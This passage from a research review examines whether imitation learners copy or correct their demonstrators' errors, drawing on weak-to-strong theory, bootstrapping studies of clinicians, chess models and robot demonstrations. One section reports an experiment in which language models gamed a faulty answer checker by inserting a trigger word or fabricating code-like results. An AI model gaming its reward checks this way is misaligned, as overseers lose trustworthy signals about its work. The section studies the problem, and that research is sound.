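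The confidence loss works only if the student has a better source of answers than its supervisor, here its earlier training on large amounts of text. If that training contained the supervisor's mistake, the loss would strengthen it. Adding random noise to the supervisor's labels made students imitate the supervisor less closely at first but did not improve their final performance, though one might expect the noise to obscure the supervisor's systematic errors.

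### Larger students copied fewer errors

A result from Burns and colleagues appears to favour the more optimistic side of the dispute. On the items the supervisor got wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller students did, although larger networks can fit more complicated patterns and so might be expected to copy mistakes more closely. Burns and colleagues infer that it may be hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data.

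This may not carry over to human supervisors. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, so it may already have a good model of how people think and where they go wrong, but it has much less reason to have learned the quirks of a small network. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the main differences between their experiments and the problem they want to solve, and they meant the test with the answer in the prompt to show an extreme version of this difference. Human text also contains many right answers, which makes it easier for a student to correct its supervisor on ordinary questions than on questions that no human can answer.

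The models also date from 2023, and most of the tasks were choices between two labels. A wrong label doesn't affect the next question, whereas a robot that knocks over a glass must then act in the changed scene.

### The part of an error that a student can represent

Later theory explains why a student can remove some predictable errors as well as random ones. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses teachers and students that use *ridge regression*, which fits a linear formula while penalising large coefficients. The teacher fits the noise in its training data if the penalty is too small, and underestimates every effect if it is too large.

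The best penalty for the teacher is σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of features and n the number of training examples. For example, it is 0.5 when the variance is 1 and there are half as many features as examples. If the teacher's penalty is at or above this value, no ordinary ridge student can beat the teacher, because a further penalty only shrinks the coefficients more. If the teacher's penalty is lower, a student with more examples than features can always beat the teacher with a suitable penalty. A student with fewer examples than features can do so only under an additional condition.

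Once trained, the teacher makes the same mistake every time it sees the same input, even if the mistake originally came from noise. The student therefore faces a systematic error, but it can partly remove this error because its own penalty discourages that kind of formula. Moniri and Hassani describe two other ways a student can beat its teacher. The student's penalty may suit the task better, or the student may learn an easy part of the task from the teacher while keeping a harder part from its earlier training. The second way is close to the situation in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

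Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a student that makes the best linear fit to a fixed set of features. Divide the supervisor's error into a part I that the student's features can represent and a part O that they cannot, so that its mean squared error is I² + O². The student inherits only the first part, and its own error is

A + I²,

where A is the error it would make even with perfect labels. The student beats its supervisor when O² is greater than A.

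The SciQ results fit this account, because the smaller classifier's mistakes were almost entirely patterns that the student's features could represent, while random reversals were unrelated to those features. The formula also means that a less accurate supervisor can produce a better student. In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 produce students with an error of either 3 or 6.

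Unlabelled data cannot show which of these will happen. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that are equally compatible with everything observable without correct answers. Training on a particular supervisor reduces the squared error by 3 under one and increases it by 1 under the other. Comparing several supervisors does not solve the problem, because their disagreements do not reveal an error they all share. A limited number of correct labels can solve it. The analysis assumes a linear student, so it does not cover a language model whose features change during training. In its review of this literature, *Trust Functions* (2026) similarly reports that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data makes correction possible.

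### Copying actions with planted mistakes

The closest equivalent for behaviour cloning is *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021). They trained controllers for four simulated walking robots and recorded them as demonstrators. At each step, with a fixed probability of up to one half, they replaced the controller's action with a wrong one. They used three kinds of wrong action: drawn evenly from the whole range, scattered around the right action, or always zero.

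The learning method trains a policy by behaviour cloning, then repeatedly trains a new one, weighting each recorded action by the probability the previous policy gave it. If a policy is flexible enough to match its data, the first round reproduces the demonstrators' proportions m, the second gives proportions that scale with m², and the fifth with m⁵. After five rounds, a 70/30 split becomes about 99/1. In this idealised case, sampling from the first policy at a temperature of 0.2 would give the same result.

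The table shows the average score across the four robots in one of the comparisons, which used 50,000 recorded actions. A score of 1 matches the original controller, and 0 matches random movement.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, one policy | 0.20 |
| Behaviour cloning, five policies averaged | 0.44 |
| Reweighted cloning, one policy | 0.37 |
| Reweighted cloning, five policies averaged | 0.75 |

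When 30 per cent of the recorded actions were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, adding demonstrations raised the reweighted policy's performance to that of the original controller, but made little difference to ordinary behaviour cloning with five policies.

The method did worse when the wrong action was always zero. Sasaki and Yamashina suggest that zero may then have become the highest peak in the distribution of actions. This can happen even when most actions are right, because identical errors form a very narrow peak.

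This experiment varied which wrong action the demonstrator took but not where the mistakes occurred, since every situation had the same chance of error. Sasaki and Yamashina said that errors that depend on the situation are more common in practice, and left them to future work. According to Sagheb and Losey, who compared their own method with Sasaki and Yamashina's, the earlier method follows demonstrators where they act consistently and ignores them where their actions vary a lot. It would therefore follow an error that the demonstrators share.

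### Wrong solutions in language-model training

Researchers can make a similar comparison with mathematical solutions, because they can generate both right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one set, while in the other a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to each type of problem.

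Comparing the right solution with a single wrong one can overstate a model's accuracy. Suppose an error can take twelve forms and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the right solution a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong one about 4 per cent. The right solution is then more probable than any single wrong one, even though the wrong solutions are as probable in total. Krestnikov therefore compared the probability of the right solution with the total probability of all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced. A model that only matches the frequencies in its training data scores 50 per cent on this measure.

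The largest of the four models in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, assigned the right solution 59.0 per cent of the total probability against random errors. Against the single false rule, it assigned the right solution 49.3 per cent when all the solutions compared were of equal length. The three smaller models scored below 50 per cent against random errors, partly because they assigned some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in their data. On the usual test against one wrong solution, the largest model was right 87.4 per cent of the time, which makes the advantage look about four times as large.

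In another result, accuracy on the usual test rose from 47 to 79 per cent when two false rules replaced one. Krestnikov first took this as evidence that training filters out unpredictable errors, but withdrew the claim because the total probability of the right solution had barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent. The wrong solutions had split their share of the probability between them. This split would still matter to anyone using the model at a low temperature, since the right solution can become the most probable one when the wrong ones are divided.

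The consistency of the errors does not fully determine the outcome. In one experiment, a single false rule changed only the first multiplication in each problem, and the 86-million-parameter model still gave the right solution a 55.6 per cent share. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. In larger models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, the right solution's share fell from 55 to 43 per cent when the model could learn which wrong solution would appear. The right solution was still more probable than that wrong one. These findings come from a single-author preprint and models trained only on artificial data, so they are weak evidence about models already trained on a lot of mathematics.

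*Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Some of the solutions contained invented formulas or false lemmas and ended in a wrong answer. When up to a quarter of the solutions were flawed, the model was about as accurate as after training on correct solutions written by people. When every solution was flawed, its accuracy fell by at most 0.09.

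Voting among the demonstrated answers cannot explain that last result, because none of them were right. The model probably kept much of what it already knew and learned the general form of a solution from the flawed examples. The experiment did not compare scattered errors with a single repeated one, so it does not show how much of that knowledge the model would keep after training on a consistent false rule.

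### Errors in a reward

Yudkowsky's argument concerns ratings that a system is trained to maximise. Reinforcement learning makes systematic errors in those ratings more dangerous because the system can change its behaviour to produce more of them, whereas an imitator is exposed to a rater's mistakes only as often as they appear in its data.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models on arithmetic with an automatic checker that sometimes made mistakes. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly affected the final performance. A checker that rejected right answers written in a certain format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

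Accepting wrong answers did more harm when the models could learn what made the checker accept them. One checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about the fiftieth training step, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the models stopped improving. Another accepted any output that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly correct working and levelled off below their normal performance. When it was "python", they began to write code-like text with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

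The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. Training could collapse even when the checker almost never accepted a wrong answer at the start, because the models learned to produce the rare outputs that fooled it. In another comparison, training collapsed with the checker that made fewer mistakes and only plateaued with the one that made more. Failing at arithmetic is far from the outcome Yudkowsky fears, but this supports his claim that learners find predictable errors.

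### Planted errors and human errors

Researchers choose the error pattern in these experiments, so the experiments cannot show which patterns people produce. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that it is easy to pick errors from which a student generalises well, such as random noise, but that these errors are a poor model of human mistakes.

Matching the overall quality of human and artificial demonstrations does not ensure that their errors follow the same pattern. Sagheb and Losey compared real demonstrations with artificial ones to which they had added evenly distributed noise. In a task called Intersection, people earned an average reward of 12.3 and the artificial demonstrators 13.1, which Sagheb and Losey take as a sign that the two did not perform entirely differently. But Burns and colleagues' six labellers were equally accurate, and their students still learned very different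 things. Two demonstrators can earn the same reward even if one slips at random and the other always fails in the same place. We would need a record of where people go wrong to know which of them a human operator resembles.

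## Human demonstrations checked against a known right answer

To find people's errors, researchers need cases where they can establish the right answer without relying on the demonstrators. Psychologists have long compared experts' forecasts with what later happened. Chess engines can score amateur players' moves, and reference works answer many questions that people commonly get wrong. Researchers have also trained models to imitate people in each of these fields.

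### Cloning an expert with a regression

Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, proposed improving managers' decisions about how much to produce and how many people to employ by imitating the managers. Bowman took the coefficients of a decision rule from the managers' past decisions instead of calculating them from costs, and tried the idea on half a dozen cases. Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, describes the premise that a manager decides well on average but may vary a lot from one decision to the next. If so, a rule that reproduces the average should do better than the manager.

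Psychologists call the method *judgmental bootstrapping*. According to *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001), the name comes from Robyn Dawes, who in 1971 reviewed studies by researchers mostly unaware of each other's work. An expert predicts the outcomes of many cases from the same list of numerical cues, such as test scores. A linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the expert's predictions. The regression doesn't use the actual outcomes, so the method is behaviour cloning with a squared-distance loss and a linear policy. The resulting formula always gives the same answer for the same cues, while a tired or distracted expert may not.

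Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the method on 29 clinical psychologists. They read the personality-test profiles, each made up of 11 scores, of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. They then rated on an 11-step scale how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings and compared the ratings and the formula's predictions with the patients' recorded diagnoses. He also averaged the 29 ratings of each profile and fitted a formula to the averages.

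| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to a typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Formula fitted to that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated in 86 per cent of comparisons, and no clinician was much better than their own formula. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 per cent of comparisons, so their advantage was not just a result of fitting and testing them on the same profiles.

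### What the formula keeps

The improvement from 0.28 to 0.31 is small, and an equation that Goldberg uses shows why. It splits a judge's accuracy r, the correlation between their predictions and the truth, into four quantities:

r = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₛ is how closely a linear formula can predict the judge's own ratings.
- Rₑ is how closely the best linear formula can predict the truth.
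- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas. It falls when the judge gives the cues the wrong relative weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas miss, and is positive if the judge knows something useful that a linear formula can't express.

The accuracy of the formula fitted to the judge is G Rₑ. Replacing the judge with the formula removes the judge's inconsistency, which amounts to setting Rₛ to 1, and discards any useful knowledge in C, but it does not change G. If a clinician relies too heavily on one score, the formula fitted to that clinician will give the score too much weight for every patient.

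The formula therefore wins when

G Rₑ (1 − Rₛ) > C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²).

For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The left side is then about 0.07 and the right side about 0.05, which is why the formula did slightly better than the clinician. For the average of all 29 clinicians, Rₛ was higher, at 0.89, because averaging removed much of the inconsistency, and C rose to 0.13. The two sides become 0.04 and 0.05, so the formula did slightly worse than the average. A more flexible imitator, such as a neural network, might have captured knowledge that the linear formula missed.

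Goldberg's figures also give a rough way to separate individual habits from shared errors, both of which remain in a formula fitted to one clinician. Averaging the clinicians' judgments should cancel most of the mistakes they made by misjudging the weights in different directions, but it raised the formula's accuracy only from 0.31 for a typical clinician to 0.33, while the best formula reached 0.46. The 0.46 is slightly inflated because it comes from the cases the formula was fitted to, but the standard correction lowers it only to about 0.45. Most of the gap between a typical clinician's formula and the best one therefore seems to come from weights that the clinicians as a group got wrong. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a simulation of several judges would reproduce any misconceptions they shared.

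The average of the clinicians was also less accurate than the best clinician, so a learner that reproduced the average would not outperform its best demonstrator. A formula fitted only to the most accurate clinician would do so, with a correlation of 0.42, but identifying that clinician requires knowing the diagnoses. Goldberg looked for a substitute and found that similarity to the group was an unreliable guide. Formulas for clinicians who resembled the group average did about as well as the average, while formulas for those who differed from it did either much better or much worse. A learner that gives more weight to demonstrators who agree with the majority would therefore have discounted the much better clinicians along with the much worse ones.

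### When experts agree on the wrong cue

One of the oldest examples of bootstrapping, a 1917 study described by Armstrong, involves a shared error. Experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop, and they largely agreed with each other. A formula for a typical expert matched their ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. It showed that the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear.

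Armstrong gives a similar example from psychiatry. Fifteen psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated with patients' suspiciousness (0.49), but suspiciousness had almost no correlation with actual assaults (−0.03). Previous assaults did help to predict violence. A model trained to imitate these psychiatrists would also predict violence from suspicious patients who were no more dangerous than others.

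Making an expert more consistent can do harm when the expert's usual choice is wrong. Armstrong points to experiments in which academic reviewers were biased against surprising findings, and remarks that researchers with new results should hope the reviewing is unreliable. An inconsistent reviewer occasionally accepts a good but surprising paper, while a formula that always applies the reviewer's average standard might never do so. A greedy imitator likewise misses the right action when demonstrators choose it only a minority of the time.

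### How general is the result?

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that these formulas improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. In Armstrong's review, they were more accurate than the unaided expert in eight of eleven comparisons and less accurate in one, with two ties. Three further studies found that the formulas improved companies' production decisions, as Bowman had proposed.

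The largest collection of results is a meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), *Determinants of linear judgment*. This working-paper version covers 259 tasks from 78 papers and almost 320,000 judgments, while the version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks. On average, judges' predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the truth. The formulas fitted to the judges would have reached 0.64, and the best linear formulas 0.79. Applying the judges' own rules consistently would have closed 0.09 of the 0.24 gap between the judges and the best linear formulas. The remaining 0.15 reflects weights that the judges got wrong. Since most papers reported only averages across judges, the data do not show how much of that 0.15 came from errors the judges shared.

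The benefit of the formula shrank with the expertise of the person being imitated, from 0.11 for novices to 0.05 for people with some training and 0.01 for experts. Experts followed a linear rule about as closely as novices did, so greater consistency does not explain most of this difference. Their C was much higher, though, at 0.17 compared with 0.03 for novices. According to Karelaia and Hogarth, a high C can mean that judges combine cues in ways a linear formula misses, or that they use information the researchers didn't record. A more powerful learner could imitate only the first, since a network whose data contain only test scores cannot learn how a doctor responds to a patient's appearance.

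Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the formulas' accuracy from published statistics and did not test the formulas on new cases. Experts and novices also worked on different tasks, although experience still reduced the benefit after adjustment for several task features. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error, which may have distorted their comparisons between studies.

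Armstrong reports that Dawes and Corrigan reanalysed four sets of data in 1974 and found that formulas giving every cue the same weight did better than formulas fitted to the experts' judgments. The experts apparently contributed to a good formula by identifying which cues matter and in which direction, but not by judging how much each one matters.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

A linear formula is a poor stand-in for a modern imitation learner. Zhang and colleagues tested their theory of transcendence on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with 50 million parameters each. They used games that people played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website with about a billion games from the period. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and another from players up to 1500. (A player's rating is an estimate of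 strength from results against other rated players.)

Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a chess game. It was not given a board or the rules, so it could write an illegal move. If it failed to produce a legal one in five attempts, it lost the game. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three levels of strength.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks its most probable move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. They were clearly stronger than anyone in their training data, but only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500 at any temperature tested.

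Zhang and colleagues then examined 100 games that the weakest players' model played at a temperature of 0.001. For each of its moves, about 38 per game, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the probability of winning after each. On average, the low temperature raised that probability by 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8 to just under 40 per cent. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 per cent.

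Lowering the temperature made little difference in most positions, but in some it raised the probability of winning by more than five points. We would expect this if weak players usually make reasonable moves and occasionally blunder in ways that differ from player to player. Suppose a fifth of players overlook a threat and each of them loses 30 points of winning probability as a result. Sampling from the players' moves then lowers the probability of winning by six points on average in that position, while choosing the most popular move avoids the loss. The average gain of 2.15 points also includes any positions in which the most popular move was worse than a random draw.

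### Why did the strongest model stop at 1500?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes more random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. If they are right, most of that gap comes from understanding that players rated 1500 all lack, so a vote among them can't supply it.

To test this, they measured how varied people's moves were. They took a million games from each set of players and picked out positions that occurred more than 100 times. For each position they calculated the entropy of the moves people chose and divided it by its largest possible value, log₂ n for n legal moves. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. The average was highest for players rated up to 1000, lower for those rated up to 1300 and lowest for those rated up to 1500.

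This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because entropy does not depend on which move is right. In a position with 30 legal moves, a 70/30 split between two of them gives a value of 0.18 whether the popular move is excellent or a blunder. Variety would also fall as players improved if they made fewer mistakes and so agreed more often on good moves. A vote would then have less to correct, even if the players shared no errors.

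The measure also covers only part of the game. Between about the sixteenth move and the endgame, most positions occur only once, so each has a single recorded move. The positions that repeat are largely openings, where stronger players may agree because they have memorised the same sequences. In a position that occurs only once, the model's "vote" must combine moves from positions that the network treats as similar, rather than count what people did there.

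Another possible explanation is a limit in the network itself. Models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both ended up near 1500, and the third did not get past it. If a network of this size can only play at about 1500 without seeing the board, that would explain all three results, whatever the pattern of human errors. Training the same network on much stronger players would help separate the two explanations, because if it then played well above 1500, the limit would have to come from the data.

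Part of the gain at low temperatures may also come from suppressing the network's own mistakes, such as tracking the pieces' positions incorrectly, rather than the players' mistakes.

A more direct test for shared errors would use Stockfish to evaluate the moves in every position with more than 100 recorded moves, and compare the most popular move's evaluation with the average for all the moves played. The share of positions in which the popular move is worse would show how often a vote fails. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the gain from taking the popular move should shrink as ratings rise, even in positions where players still make many mistakes.

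### Maia

In 2020, McIlroy-Young and colleagues published Maia, an earlier family of chess networks meant to predict human moves rather than to win. Each network learned from players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100–1200 up to 1900–2000. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' models, the Maia networks receive the board position as input. They play their most probable move without looking ahead.

The developers note that the chess networks are stronger than the players they learned from, and attribute this to the networks playing the typical move for players at that level. On Lichess, the version trained on players rated around 1100 has held ratings several hundred points above that, but the version trained on players rated around 1900 has shown no comparable gain.

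Maia's advantage over weak players cannot come from suppressing confusion about where the pieces are, since the network sees the board. It also cannot come from a few much better players in the training data, because each rating band is only 100 points wide. The simplest remaining explanation is that weak players' mistakes vary enough that the most popular move is better than a typical player's choice. The smaller gain at the top of the range is harder to interpret, since a network that doesn't look ahead may be unable to reproduce stronger players' calculations.

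The comparison is also inexact because a bot's rating depends on who chooses to play against it, and because a bot doesn't get tired or run short of time. Zhang and colleagues used three of the Maia bots to calibrate Stockfish's rating, so the two sets of results are not entirely independent.

### Falsehoods that people repeat

In text, the demonstrators are writers and the actions are the words they chose. If writers' mistakes were independent, a model trained on enough writers would be right about most things. Abreu and colleagues simulated this with invented facts about fictional people and places. Each simulated writer had a 20 per cent chance of knowing a given fact and otherwise stated a randomly corrupted version. A small language model trained on 100 such writers answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly when it took the most probable answer. When answers were sampled at a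 temperature of 1, models in this setting were about as accurate as the individual writers.

Popular misconceptions are systematic errors, because many people make the same false claim, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. They called a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it is likely under the distribution of text the model learned from. The training objective favors such answers, so fitting the same text more closely makes the problem worse.

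The best model tested gave truthful answers to 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. Within most families of models, the larger ones were less truthful. For example, a version of GPT-J with 6 billion parameters did 17 percentage points worse than a related model with 125 million. Larger models did better on trivia questions of similar form that did not involve a misconception, so the way the questions were written probably did not cause their lower truthfulness.

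The trend is weaker evidence about human error than it appears, for two reasons. First, the researchers wrote the questions to draw false answers, and discarded some that the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly. The score therefore does not estimate how often misconceptions dominate ordinary text. Second, the test counts evasive answers as truthful, and small models gave more answers that were true but uninformative. Part of the decline with size came from larger models giving definite answers.

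The trend ended when developers changed how they trained their models. In 2022 OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human demonstrations and ratings, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as the original. The following year it reported that GPT-4 was only slightly better than its predecessor on the test after learning to predict text, but much better after training on human ratings. The model must have at least partly learned the correct answers already, and training on the ratings made it more likely to give them. This resembles the case in which a reward shifts an imitator from a common mistake to a rarer right answer, and it depends on the raters not sharing the misconception.

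A high score is now hard to interpret. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a recent model may have learned them from its training data. In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a simple set of rules could in principle score 79.6 per cent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, by exploiting patterns in the answer options. That same month, Evans and colleagues released a revised version with two options per question. Neither version measures how a model would handle a misconception that its developers have not noticed, because every question concerns a belief that somebody has already corrected.

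### Separating the causes

In the experiments with planted errors, researchers could hold the error rate fixed and change only the pattern of errors. They can rarely do this with human data. Raising the rating limit in the chess experiment changed how often players erred, which errors they made and which positions they reached, all at once. Similarly, a larger language model both fits its training text better and gives fewer evasive answers.

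The human data can show whether shared errors large enough to matter in practice occur without anyone planting them. Goldberg's 29 clinicians are the clearest case, because they all rated the same patients from the same scores, and pooling their ratings left most of the misweighting in place. However, the study measured errors against recorded diagnoses made by other clinicians, so it would miss any misconceptions that both groups shared. Chess has a more independent standard, but Stockfish evaluates each move assuming strong play, and a move that loses against an engine can be a sensible gamble against a weak opponent.

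Separating random errors from individual habits requires the same person to face the same situation more than once. Most chess middlegame positions never come up twice, and a language model's training data usually doesn't identify the writer. Goldberg's formulas count a departure from a linear rule as inconsistency, even if the clinician was perfectly following a more complicated rule.

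## Where demonstrators' errors fall and how far they are shared

Treating demonstrator error as independent noise assumes that people are equally likely to go wrong at any point in a task and that they go wrong in different ways. Only the second assumption matters for a vote, because a greedy imitator can still be right where errors are frequent, as long as no single wrong move is more common than the right one. We know more from research on human error about where mistakes occur than about whether people make the same ones.

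### Forty passers-by and a robot arm

The most direct study of non-expert demonstrators is by Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration Sidetracks*. They set up a robot arm in the atrium of a university building and recruited 40 people who happened to walk past. Each had up to three minutes to practise with an Xbox controller and then a single attempt to pick up a jar of topping and pour it over ice cream. The researchers replayed every recording in a simulator. Two robotics experts labelled behaviour that was not optimal, which the paper calls *sidetracks*, and a third checked the labels. There are four kinds:

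- *Exploration*: moving the arm in several directions without advancing the task, often at the start.
- *Mistake*: a run of similar movements that contributes nothing or does harm.
- *Alignment*: moving back and forth near an object and ending up closer to the right position.
- *Pause*: at least one second without any command.

Sidetracks took up about 48 per cent of the recorded time, with an average of 14 or 15 per person, yet 33 of the 40 people completed the task. All four kinds of sidetrack count as errors if judged by speed, but much of this behaviour was not an error if judged by outcome. Alignment by definition improves the arm's position, and someone who stops to look before closing the gripper may succeed because of the pause.

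A sensible workaround can still harm a learner. A pause is a run of identical zero commands, and Sasaki and Yamashina's cloning method did worse when the planted wrong action was always zero. If half the operators stop above the jar, a policy whose only input is the current position may learn to stop there too. Stopping leaves the position unchanged, so the policy may never start moving again. Fang and colleagues did not train a learner on the recordings, so how much the sidetracks would harm one is unknown.

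### How much clustering would chance produce?

Fang and colleagues conclude that sidetracks are systematic because they cluster around changes of sub-task, such as from approaching the jar to grasping it. They found 54.7 per cent of sidetracks in windows around these changes, and they say the windows cover 40 per cent of the time steps. If so, sidetracks were about 1.8 times as frequent per time step inside the windows as outside.

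Their other measure is harder to interpret. They report that 52 per cent of Explorations, 59 per cent of Mistakes and 38 per cent of Pauses happened within four seconds of a change, in demonstrations that lasted 84 seconds on average. The task has seven phases, so there are six changes. If the window extends four seconds either side of each change, the windows cover as much as 48 of the 84 seconds, or 57 per cent, and none of the three figures is clearly above chance. If each window is four seconds long, they cover 29 per cent, and all three figures are well above chance. The paper describes the window both ways and gives no chance baseline or significance test.

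The clearest spatial result is that 73 per cent of Alignments began and ended within 10 centimetres of a jar or the cup. This partly follows from the definition of an Alignment, because people can only align the arm with a target when they are near one.

The evidence that errors cluster is therefore moderate, and it shows only when and where people depart from the best path, not whether they depart in the same direction. If half the operators overshoot the jar to the left and half to the right, their errors occur in the same place but still cancel out. Each person also gave only one demonstration, so the data cannot distinguish a personal habit from a slip.

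### Operators of different skill

For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six operators control simulated robot arms with smartphones. Each operator gave 50 demonstrations of most tasks. The researchers sorted the operators into three pairs, "better", "okay" and "worse". Beliaev and colleagues later used the recordings of one task, putting a square nut on a rod, to test whether a learner could estimate each person's skill.

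Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, measured how consistent these operators were by grouping moments when the robot was in a similar state and calculating how much the recorded actions varied within each group. The table combines the two studies' results for the square nut. The success rates come from Mandlekar and colleagues and cover ordinary behaviour cloning and a recurrent network, which uses information from recent moments as well as the current one.

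| Operators | Average length (steps) | Success, ordinary cloning | Success, with memory | Variance of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 185 | 59% | 66% | 0.062 |
| Okay | 265 | 27% | 45% | 0.099 |
| Worse | 357 | 22% | 39% | 0.061 |

Belkhale and colleagues report that less consistent actions often go with worse policies. The first two rows fit this pattern, but the third does not, because the least skilled pair were as consistent by this measure as the most skilled and still produced the worst policies. The same happened in a task with a drink can. Belkhale and colleagues noticed that the inexperienced operators gripped different parts of the nut instead of its handle, and they suspect that a measure based on single moments misses such differences in strategy. An operator who grips the wrong part and then moves smoothly looks consistent at every step. Low variance can also mean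 that people are consistently wrong, so a filter that keeps the most consistent demonstrations could keep a shared error. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, found a similar weakness with a planted error, a gripper that opened too early. Two filters rated the flawed demonstrations above the good ones.

Mixing skill levels had opposite effects on different learners. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the worse pair of operators' 100 demonstrations of the square nut task to the better pair's 100, the success rate of ordinary cloning fell from 59 to 47 per cent, while that of the network with memory rose from 66 to 73. The network with memory may be able to tell hesitant operators from fluent ones by their recent movements, and so treat their habits separately. Memory would also help a policy get past a pause. The experiment does not show which of these explains the gain.

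Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, provide stronger evidence of individual habits, because they had the correct steering angle for every moment from a path-planning program. They showed 34 people recordings of a simulated car on its way to a target and asked them to steer as the car should have steered. A neural network then learned to predict the correct angle from each person's steering and a few numbers summarising that person's style. On a recording held back from training, the network's corrections improved the steering by 63 per cent.

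The learned numbers correlated strongly with whether a person turned the wheel too far or not far enough (−0.69) and whether they turned it late or early (0.70). Much of what looks like noise in pooled data could therefore be predicted from who was steering. But the network could also learn corrections that apply to everyone, so the 63 per cent may include shared errors.

### Errors that come from the recording method

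All 34 drivers steered a car that did not respond to them. Engineers often collect corrections this way, for instance with DAgger. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested how well people give such corrections. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. In one condition, each student gave 60 demonstrations by remote control. In the other, each gave 20 that way, then watched half-speed videos of the robot's 40 attempts and marked with a mouse what it should have done. The robot succeeded about 60 per cent of the time in the first condition and 40 per cent in the second.

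The students may have labelled badly, or the robot's mistakes may have led it into situations that were harder to learn from. To check the labelling, the researchers asked five of the students to demonstrate by remote control and then reproduce their own commands with the mouse. The correlation between the original and reproduced commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement.

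The 2016 paper calls the corrections "highly inconsistent". A year later, Laskey, Lee and Goldberg (2017), in *DART*, wrote that correcting a robot afterwards "may add systematic noise". The correlations do not settle which description is better. A student who always marked movements twice as large as they should be would have a correlation of 1, because correlation ignores a constant error of scale or direction. The low correlations therefore cannot come from simple exaggeration alone, but they could come from random scatter or from errors that follow a more complicated rule. In a simulated grid where the researchers replaced labels at random with a probability of 0.3, the learner overcame the errors given enough data. Nobody has shown that collecting more corrections of this kind from people would also overcome their errors.

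Corrections work better when people can see their effect, though the evidence for this is weak. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience took control of a robot whenever its attempt to hang up a mug was going wrong. Over three rounds of training, the cumulative share of time in which they intervened fell from 16.1 to 11.8 per cent for one operator, from 34.6 to 19.9 per cent for another and from 16.4 to 14.7 per cent for the third. This suggests that the corrections were useful, but operators would also intervene less if they overlooked problems.

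The controls can shape everyone's behaviour in the same way. In Fang and colleagues' recordings, people moved the arm in only one direction at a time in 75 per cent of the steps in which it moved, probably because each stick or button on the controller handled one direction. Moving this way turns a diagonal path into a staircase. A learner that averages people's commands recovers the diagonal if some move sideways first and others forwards first, but learns the staircase if everyone moves sideways first.

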